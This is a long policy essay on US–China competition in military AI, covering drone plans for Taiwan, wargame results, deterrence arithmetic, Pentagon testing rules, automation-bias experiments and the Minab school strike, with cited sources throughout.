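Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They do not see the secrecy and tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China does not talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a government in a race. In 2024, an American congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan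 Project-like program" to build AI with general human-level abilities.

American companies have also promoted the idea of an arms race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He argues that companies and officials use the supposed race as a reason to avoid regulation. Rendall and colleagues allow that these companies and officials may also believe what they say.

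The case that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence rests mostly on public statements and visible behaviour, and a secret programme could leave both unchanged. Some Chinese companies do have similar ambitions. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, the company's primary objective. That is a company's goal rather than the state's, but companies are also doing most of the work in the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest as a criticism of people who treat a Chinese government race to superintelligence as an established fact. Rendall and colleagues fear that if this belief spreads, the Chinese government may feel compelled to race.

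Evidence about one of these competitions has little bearing on the other. The PLA's notices to suppliers are not evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about superintelligence even as the PLA prepares to use AI against American submarines. The two competitions overlap in that both require advanced chips, and a powerful general model can itself be a weapon in cyber operations.

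### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials and experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. It had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of producing missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

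The Cold War missile gap was in America's favour. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) takes its figures from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear planning at RAND. According to Ellsberg, a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The Army and the Navy had doubted higher estimates of the Soviet force, but their objections had little influence.

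The United States kept building and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union, which was behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 and had built more than a thousand intercontinental ones by about 1970. This resembles the case in Richardson's model where one country overestimates the other and both end up with more weapons. But this overestimate does not explain the whole build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, knew by the end of 1961 that there was no missile gap, and he settled on 1,000 missiles partly because the Air Force wanted many more.

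Estimates can also be too low. Albert Wohlstetter, another strategist who had worked at RAND, compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built, and found in 1974 that most were underestimates. A mistaken fear may also be reasonable at the time. American scientists urged their government to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. According to the Bulletin's article, the scientists were still right to press ahead, given how little they knew.

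Satellites eventually let American analysts count Soviet missiles, but they cannot show how well an AI model recognises ships. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher cited in the same article, has shown that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so a rival might spend heavily to match a capability that does not exist. China's public displays of drone swarms could mislead American planners, and Chinese planners could as easily be misled. If they believed the anonymous American claim that AI lets the United States hit 5,000 targets in a day, they would be preparing for a capability that the strike totals from Iran do not confirm.

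The Bulletin also dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap with China, arguing that the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. Chinese language models have since come much closer to American ones, so some of that reassurance is out of date. American analysts can download and test many of the Chinese models, though they could not test Soviet missiles. They cannot test the PLA's sonar software or the programs that control its swarms, so a mistaken estimate of those systems could last for years.

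## Would faster adoption help deter or defeat an attack on Taiwan?

Faster adoption of AI could help American forces defeat an invasion of Taiwan if it put enough working drones near the island before the fighting began. It is much less certain that faster adoption would also deter Beijing from attacking. In most published wargames that focus on drones, the drones are useful but not decisive, and American engineers have not yet built drones that reliably recognise enemy ships on their own.

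The case for faster adoption rests on five claims: that faster decisions win engagements, that cheap autonomous craft can offset China's lead in shipbuilding, that jamming makes remote control unreliable, that forces learn to use new systems only by using them, and that visible strength deters. If all five are true, delay is dangerous, because a war could start before a more cautious programme had delivered anything.

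### The Hellscape plan

Admiral Paparo's "Hellscape" is the best-known plan that depends on these claims. The Taipei Times (2024), citing his interview with a Washington Post columnist, reported that he would send thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft into the Taiwan Strait as soon as a Chinese invasion fleet began to cross. He wanted to make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month" so that the rest of his forces had time to arrive. Paparo thought China was planning a "short, sharp war" that would end before other countries could respond, according to The Washington Times (2024).

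The plan makes military sense because an invasion fleet is vulnerable while it carries troops and tanks across open water, and warships from Hawaii could reach Taiwan well within a month. But Paparo has not published how many drones he would need. If "thousands" means 5,000, he could lose about 170 a day for 30 days. At that rate, the few hundred drones that Replicator had delivered by its deadline would have lasted two or three days.

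The drones would also have to be near Taiwan when the war began. Those that can reach Taiwan from Guam cost far more than the ones Ukraine uses, and transport crews would have to deliver shorter-range models under fire. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore suggests storing some American drones on Taiwan in peacetime, though it warns that this would be politically risky. Taiwan could also build its own. In July 2026 a US diplomat said the island needed a "hornet's nest" of drones (Blanchard, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*, 2026).

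### Do faster decisions win battles?

A commander who decides first can strike before the enemy moves, so the US Air Force has tested how much time AI can save. In one 2025 experiment, it asked people and AI tools to plan an attack using a set list of targets, aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI tools were 400 times faster per plan, but some of their plans would have failed. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather.

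Someone has to find those errors before aircraft take off. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, ten plans take just over ten minutes, and the speed advantage over human planners falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. That still saves a lot of time, but it depends on officers who resist automation bias and know enough to spot subtle mistakes.

The next experiment went much better. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable, according to Henley in the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The organisers also had to add weather effects by hand because their simulation could not fully represent them.

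Quick planning matters most when a target is about to move or an enemy missile is on its way, because even perfect plans would not make ships sail faster or produce more missiles.

### Jet skis against shipyards

The United States cannot match China's shipbuilding, but it leads the world in making jet skis. A US Navy project called Whiplash set out to turn them into armed boats that navigate and attack on their own. Manson told The Wire China that the CIA had smuggled early versions into Ukraine and that one later washed up in Turkey, alarming Pentagon officials who feared it would expose American involvement. The name Whiplash has disappeared from budget documents, but a project that matches its description continues. Manson thinks the jet skis could become part of Hellscape.

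The best evidence for using cheap boats comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine, with almost no navy of its own, used explosive drone boats and anti-ship missiles to deny the Russian navy control of some areas. A large warship can destroy many incoming boats and missiles, but each one uses up ammunition, and the defending country can stand to lose far more boats than the invading navy can stand to lose ships.

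This idea had support in the Pacific, unlike Maven in its early years. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator, and her former speechwriter, Sherman, recall that Indo-Pacific Command had put cheap autonomous systems at the top of a list of technologies it wanted sooner. *Move Fast and Scale*, their paper, describes the PLA's rapid modernisation as the main reason for the programme's urgency. They are defending their own record, but the command's request supports their account.

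China can build cheap craft too, and probably more of them. Hicks and Sherman concede that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. CNAS concluded in 2024 that China was better placed than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion. It cited the war in Ukraine as a warning. Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways of using drones, but Russia adapted and produced drones in numbers that Ukraine could not match.

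A simple count of drones makes China's position look better than it is. To take Taiwan, the PLA has to land an army and keep it supplied, and small drones can't carry tanks. American and Taiwanese forces could win by sinking transport ships, even with fewer drones than China.

Cost is a more serious problem for the United States. An ordinary jet ski would run out of fuel long before it covered the 600 kilometres from Okinawa, so the navy needs larger boats or a way to launch small ones near Taiwan. The navy's autonomous speedboats can cost a few million dollars each, according to Jeans, a Reuters reporter. Replicator's entire $1 billion would have bought only about 330 boats at $3 million each. The manufacturer BlackSea was already making dozens of boats a month by August 2025, according to the Reuters report in Dawn.

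### Jamming and target recognition

Jamming is the strongest reason to make drones autonomous. In Ukraine, many pilots now steer drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the aircraft, because an enemy cannot jam it. A cable is not practical for a drone launched from a ship far out at sea, so the drone would have to find and attack its target by itself.

Goalkeeper, another American project, is an attempt to build such a drone. The Office of Naval Research and its partners first designed it to take off from the side of a ship and defend that ship, then tried to adapt it to attack enemy vessels. Manson said on a podcast with Bateman in March 2026 that the CIA had taken a basic version to Ukraine for trials. She also said that neither Goalkeeper nor Whiplash was quite ready, and that automatic target recognition, including Maven's, had not worked well on such drones.

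Undersea drones have an even harder time seeing. In *Aquatic Tiger*, a wargame report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Garlauskas (2026) explains that a small underwater drone has a mast about a metre high. Ocean swells are often one to two metres, so waves keep blocking its view. The drone also has trouble judging how far away a ship is. Its battery allows only a short burst of speed, so if it misjudges the distance and starts its attack too early, it may never catch the ship.

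A submerged drone that stays silent to avoid detection cannot request permission to fire. According to Garlauskas's report, this could make it hard to comply with the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

Engineers may not need to solve all of this to stop an invasion. CNAS recommends cheap attack drones with fairly simple autonomy, in large enough numbers to overwhelm the Chinese navy's defences. Amid a dense fleet of transports, a drone that can distinguish a large ship from open water might be good enough. Such a drone would be far less suitable during a blockade, when Chinese coast guard vessels and merchant ships from many countries would share the same waters.

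### Do forces have to use a system to learn from it?

Maven's history and Replicator's tests both support the claim that troops discover problems that developers miss. In June 2025, engineers were towing self-driving boats out of a Californian harbour when one suddenly switched to autonomous mode. Its software was programmed to keep it 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It swerved, capsized the towboat and then headed for the captain in the water. Another captain blocked it with his boat, and a third crew rescued the first captain, who was not seriously injured.

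Investigators found that someone on the dock had disabled the safety lock by mistake. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post reprinting the episode from Manson's book, engineers then added a physical button to prevent such accidents, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator was not its employee and that its software had shown it could control craft from different manufacturers together.

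The engineers learned these lessons in a test, before the boats carried live ammunition. This supports testing early and often, but not sending unfinished weapons to the fleet. The accident happened less than two months before Replicator's deadline. Replicator's managers were still not comfortable arming an uncrewed boat, and more time at sea would have helped them more than a larger order.

Hicks and Sherman make a better case for learning by doing in Pentagon procurement. They wanted Replicator to expose the rules and habits that stop a successful prototype from going into mass production. An office can learn what those obstacles are only by trying to buy something in large numbers. They also point out that the programme's approach outlasted the change of president, and that Paparo began his answer with "It's alive" when asked about it in December 2025.

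### What the wargames found

Wargames are the closest available test of the whole plan. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review of Taiwan games from 2016 to 2023, found results ranging from a quick Taiwanese surrender to a bloody Chinese defeat. American and Taiwanese chances of victory fell over those years. This trend supports the case for new weapons, but the wide range of results also shows how much they depend on the designers' assumptions.

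The most widely cited game, CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, examined an invasion and was not designed to test drones. It is a useful baseline for the three sets of games and simulations that did focus on drones. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes work by the Air Force and RAND. CNAS held a tabletop exercise for its drone study, and Garlauskas's team tested undersea drones.

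| Game | Runs | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 24 | China attempts an amphibious invasion; 3 runs used the basic assumptions and 21 varied them | Invasion usually failed, with heavy losses on all sides |
| Air Force and RAND | A series of games and simulations | Large swarms of cheap drones work together with little human control | Swarms were decisive |
| CNAS | One tabletop exercise | Players devise new ways to use drones in a war over Taiwan | The wider study concluded that drones alone would not win |
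| Aquatic Tiger | One game of three turns | AI-controlled undersea drones, still in development, are available in a few years | Drones were useful but not decisive, and the war had no end in sight |

If an invasion usually fails even without Hellscape, drones might be most valuable for winning with fewer losses. CSIS estimated that the United States would lose 3,200 troops in the first three weeks, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023). Players in the CSIS wargame also quickly used up their long-range weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, so cheap drones that could hit some of the targets would help. But Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* notes another lesson from the game, that Ukraine-style aid would not work for Taiwan because China's blockade would cut it off. Any drones for Taiwan's own troops would have to be there already.

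The RAND simulations are the best evidence that drones could decide the war. David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, said that 1,000 fast drones over the Taiwan Strait could attack Chinese aircraft and look much like American F-35 fighters on radar. China would waste missiles on them, according to Taiwan News. The simulations assume swarms that share data over a network and operate without human control, a capability that Replicator's managers struggled to obtain.

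Aquatic Tiger was less encouraging. Over two days in November 2025, a team of former officials and other experts playing China began with a quarantine of Taiwan, then moved to a blockade and missile strikes. In the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait, China destroyed American undersea drones faster than replacements could arrive. Garlauskas's contributors listed some cheap ways to destroy them, including fishing gear, nets and modified equipment for containing oil spills. The drones did much better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where they swarmed and sank Chinese ships.

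The result casts some doubt on Hellscape, since Paparo wants to fight in the Taiwan Strait itself. But the American team treated the drones largely as a separate force, while Paparo would combine them with boats and aircraft. The umpires also doubted that small warheads could do much damage to large ships. The leader of the American team later argued that the umpires had underrated the drones, which in large numbers could act as a moving minefield along the routes an invasion fleet would have to take.

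None of these games can give the odds of a real war. The invasion failed in most of CSIS's 24 runs, but those runs reflect the assumptions CSIS chose to try, so the share that failed is not the probability that a real invasion would fail. A game that assumes a drone swarm works can show what the swarm might achieve, but not whether engineers can build it. A game that starts with an invasion also can't show whether drones would have prevented it. Beijing could instead choose a blockade, which CSIS has gamed 26 times (CSIS's *Lights Out?*) and which would give Hellscape no landing fleet to attack.

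### A deterrence sum

Deterrence depends on what Beijing expects to happen. Suppose it would gain 100 from a successful attack, lose 150 from a failed one, and get 0 if it did nothing. If p is the chance of success, an attack is worth

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.6. With a 0.7 chance of success, an attack is worth 25, so Beijing attacks. If American drones cut the chance to 0.5, an attack is worth −25, so Beijing does not attack.

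The drones will deter Beijing only if it believes they will work. Suppose they would cut the chance of a successful invasion from 0.7 to 0.5, but Beijing thinks they are only 30 per cent likely to work. It then estimates its chance of success at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, and it attacks. The United States would have to fight even though its drones were good enough to make the invasion a bad bet. With these numbers, Beijing is deterred only if it thinks the drones are more than 50 per cent likely to work.

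*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, found that many Chinese military experts respect the basic idea behind Hellscape, the American plan to use large numbers of cheap drones, even though a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said its American advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". Some of the experts see the plan partly as an attempt to weaken China's resolve. Easton judges that the Party leadership finds Hellscape disquieting but is probably not convinced that it has succeeded. He infers this from public statements, which may not reflect what the leaders think, but Replicator's missed target gives them good reason for doubt.

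A public demonstration could convince Beijing that the drones work, but it would also help Chinese engineers counter them. Suppose it raises Beijing's belief that the drones work from 30 to 90 per cent. If Chinese countermeasures then raise an attack's chance of success against working drones from 50 to 55 per cent, Beijing's overall estimate of success is about 57 per cent, and it is still deterred. If they raise that chance to 62 per cent, the overall estimate is about 63 per cent and Beijing attacks, even though it is almost sure the drones work. The experts Easton studied have already proposed laser weapons for ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines.

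Publicity also carries a political risk. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, asks whether an admiral who publicly describes his battle plan gives up Washington's ambiguity about defending the island. A clearer threat may deter better, but it may also persuade Beijing that it must plan to fight the United States from the first day of a war.

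A new weapon can even make an attack more likely before it arrives. Suppose Beijing has a 0.65 chance of success now and expects this to fall to 0.5 when the drones arrive in two years. An attack today is worth 12.5 to Beijing, while one in two years would be worth −25. If its chance of success were going to stay at 0.65, Beijing could wait and hope for a peaceful settlement, but if it expects that chance to fall, it has a reason to attack before the drones arrive and an attack is no longer worthwhile.

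The threshold can also fall. If Beijing came to think that doing nothing meant losing Taiwan for good, and valued that outcome at −30 instead of 0, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above 0.48. The leader of the Chinese team in Aquatic Tiger expected Beijing to reason in a similar way. He thought it would go to war because it had concluded that peaceful unification was no longer possible. He also thought undersea drones might change how the PLA fought but would not deter it.

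The danger of a closing gap counts more against long, well-publicised programmes than against fast ones. If the United States did nothing while the PLA improved, Beijing's chance of success might rise above the threshold anyway. Drones that arrived quickly, before much publicity, would leave China less time to prepare or to strike first, and American officials could then show enough of them to be believed. With Replicator, officials instead made a public promise two years ahead and then missed it.

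## What does haste cost in reliability and civilian lives?

Getting AI to the Pacific before a war will help little if it fails there or leads American forces to attack the wrong people. The clearest warning so far came on the first day of the war with Iran, when missiles hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people. The evidence points to old data and missing checks more than to a faulty algorithm. Haste makes such accidents more likely mainly by weakening the checks that would prevent them.

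### How hurry produces errors

Maven's recognition models did badly in jungle and snow because their developers had not prepared them for either. Engineers can find such faults before troops do only by testing a system in the conditions where troops will use it, preferably against someone trying to jam or deceive it.

Those tests are slow partly for statistical reasons. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts, because a system that failed that often would have only a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They also have to repeat the trials for each new setting and after each important change. Testing a drone boat takes longer than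 testing a language model, which a computer can ask thousands of questions overnight, because the boat has to go to sea for every trial.

Haste also makes people less likely to report faults. A manager who has promised delivery by a certain date has little reason to look for faults, and troops who work around a problem may never tell the developers, leaving the next unit to discover it for itself.

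The effect on review is easier to calculate. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Suppose 20 teams had reviewed those targets around the clock (Central Command has not published the actual number of teams).

| Targets a day | One target every | Time for each, with 20 teams | Teams needed for an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (average for the war with Iran) | 4 minutes | 85 minutes | 15 |
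| 1,000 (first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 (an official's claim of capacity) | 17 seconds | under 6 minutes | 209 |

In half an hour, a team could compare recent satellite pictures with older ones and look up what a building is used for. In six minutes, it could probably do little more than confirm that the building is still there. Suppose that 1 per cent of proposed targets are mistakes, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of those mistakes in half an hour but only 50 per cent in six minutes. At 1,000 targets a day, with half an hour for each, one mistake gets through. At 5,000 a day, with six minutes for each, 25 do, so five times as many targets produce 25 times as many wrongful strikes.

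The calculation applies best to targets that appear during the fighting, such as mobile missile launchers. It applies less well to buildings, which planners can choose months before a war and check without rushing if they have the time and staff.

### What American rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before full development begins, and again before troops receive them. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the officials who buy weapons, oversees the standards for realistic tests and for collecting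 data once a weapon is in service.

The directive lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior approvals, but not the testing, in cases of "urgent military need". It doesn't cover the Central Intelligence Agency (Human Rights Watch, 2023), which reportedly took early versions of two American autonomous weapons to Ukraine.

A larger gap is that the directive excludes software that isn't a weapon. This probably leaves out the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that it is equally unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit. Some terms are vague even for weapons. An operator may send drones against a particular formation of tanks without the senior approvals, but the rules don't make clear whether the drones may hunt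 those tanks one by one if the formation scatters before the drones arrive.

### Fewer testers, faster deadlines

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 people to about 45, MIT Technology Review reported. He said an internal review had found redundant work there. The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed services still run their own tests, but they have a stake in the results because they want the weapons.

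Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators.

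President Trump's June directive to the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, takes this to mean that the administration requires both speed and safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and provided no money for it. They are right about the money, but Trump did give the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. He also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

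Congress may tighten the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into law and require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses so that units could learn from each other's accidents. But the committee wants the test office to make sure that the systems work, and that office is shrinking.

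### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may defer to the machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on such deference in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After practicing, participants gave a first answer. Some then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either well tested or less so. All participants could then change their answer.

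People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course would. Many users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website, probably know only a little about AI.

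In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affected decisions to kill. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted their choice, participants reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other, although the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

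An automated aid can also do harm when it fails to report an event. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a usually reliable aid. When the aid failed to announce events, the students using it noticed only 59 per cent of them. Students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events.

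None of these participants were trained targeting staff, and Holbrook's task was so hard that people doing it had good reason to doubt their own memory. Professionals might do better, but they would also be tired, hurried and used to software that is usually right.

### An airstrike in Iraq

On 2 February 2024 the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A Central Command official later told Bloomberg that recognition software had helped to find targets for those strikes. One of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. It is not publicly known whether software picked out the place where he died, so accounts that call him the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted airstrike go a little beyond the evidence.

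### The school in Minab

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, with two cruise missiles on 28 February 2026, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

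The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry also found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A Reuters investigation carried in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had also had a public website for years. These well-established facts mean that a careful check could have revealed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that American forces failed to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

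The explanations for the missing check come mostly from anonymous officials. Three told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence had been ignored, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not share data.

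Accounts of AI's part in the school strike differ. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes summarises them, said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System then included it among the recommended targets. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. These accounts are compatible, because software that works as designed will recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a naval facility.

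Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. ProPublica found that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection programme in 2025, when Hegseth made "lethality" the priority. Looking for schools near military bases was the kind of work those specialists did, though nobody can be certain they would have caught the error.

Slower adoption of AI might not have saved the school, because the wrong label was about a decade old and could also have misled staff using paper lists. In 1999, long before Maven, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the US government blamed maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new address. But Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and those hours had given staff a chance to notice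 mistakes. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so it remains uncertain how much bad data, overtrust and staff cuts each contributed.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why rivals might neglect safety even when both fear an accident. It models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

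A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. The rival gains from doing so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. That is true whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

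The risk also depends on what the teams know. The next table gives the average risk for two teams with e = 1, when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill counts relative to cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Risk if the maximum is 1 | Risk if the maximum is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
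| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about the state of the race cannot tell whether taking a risk will change the result, so taking one has a definite downside and only a possible benefit. When both teams know that the race is close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

The model applies only partly to weapons. In it, one team wins outright, and precautions just slow a team down. But an unreliable weapon is also less effective. A missile that hits a rock is wasted, and a faulty drone boat can capsize its own towboat. Each military therefore has its own reasons to test, which makes the pressure to skip precautions weaker than in the model.

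Militaries have much stronger reasons to prevent some errors than others. An American drone that attacks an American ship will immediately get the attention of the admirals in charge. A strike on the wrong building in a foreign city may have few consequences for the attacker unless somebody investigates. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken protection for civilians than protection against friendly fire.

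The result about information is also a poor argument for secrecy. Teams in the model know the range of possible capabilities even when they know nothing else, but real governments may lack that knowledge and develop exaggerated fears.

### What supporters of speed reply

Delay can also lead to deaths. Better recognition software might have prevented some past strikes on civilians, as Maven's test on the video of the shepherd suggests. If slow adoption made a war over Taiwan more likely, or longer, many more people could die than in any single targeting error. That argument depends on AI affecting deterrence enough, which is uncertain.

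Supporters also point out that people misidentify targets without AI. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighter jets over the Red Sea in about a minute. One hit a jet, and the other passed within one or two plane lengths of a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Navy investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Software should therefore be compared with tired, hurried people rather than with perfection. But Maven's published scores have mostly been below those of human analysts. A fault in widely used software can also recur at every headquarters that uses it, while a person's mistake usually affects one engagement.

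The third reply is that some faults appear only when a system is in use. In Somalia, Maven's software analysed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered and distracted the analysts. As Manson recounts in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the team then sent an expert in drone video to work beside them. For instance, they had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

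Manson also said that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". People under the drones would have suffered from some of the mistakes the team made while learning, and nobody asked for their consent. The analysts could have found the flickering boxes just as well by running the software alongside their normal work, without letting it influence any strike.

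### Quick for paperwork, slow for weapons?

A natural compromise is to adopt AI quickly for low-risk tasks and slowly for lethal ones. A chatbot that shortens an email badly does little harm, and the user can correct it. American rules already do this to some extent, requiring far stricter approval for autonomous weapons than for other software.

Even a clerical use of AI can have lethal results. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look reliable. American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked at the underlying intelligence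 and stopped the operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays this account from four people familiar with the episode. CNN also found that the military had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

Answering a question, formatting a report and keeping a database of buildings up to date would all count as low-risk office work, but the last of these went wrong before Minab. A better rule would base the level of risk on what people may do with the result. If an AI-written summary could lead to a boarding or a strike, someone should check its claims against the original evidence before it circulates.

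Bateman and Manson discussed why planners would accept more recognition errors in a cleared area of sea than in a city full of civilians. Some lethal systems, such as the Phalanx gun on American warships, can act quickly with little danger to bystanders.

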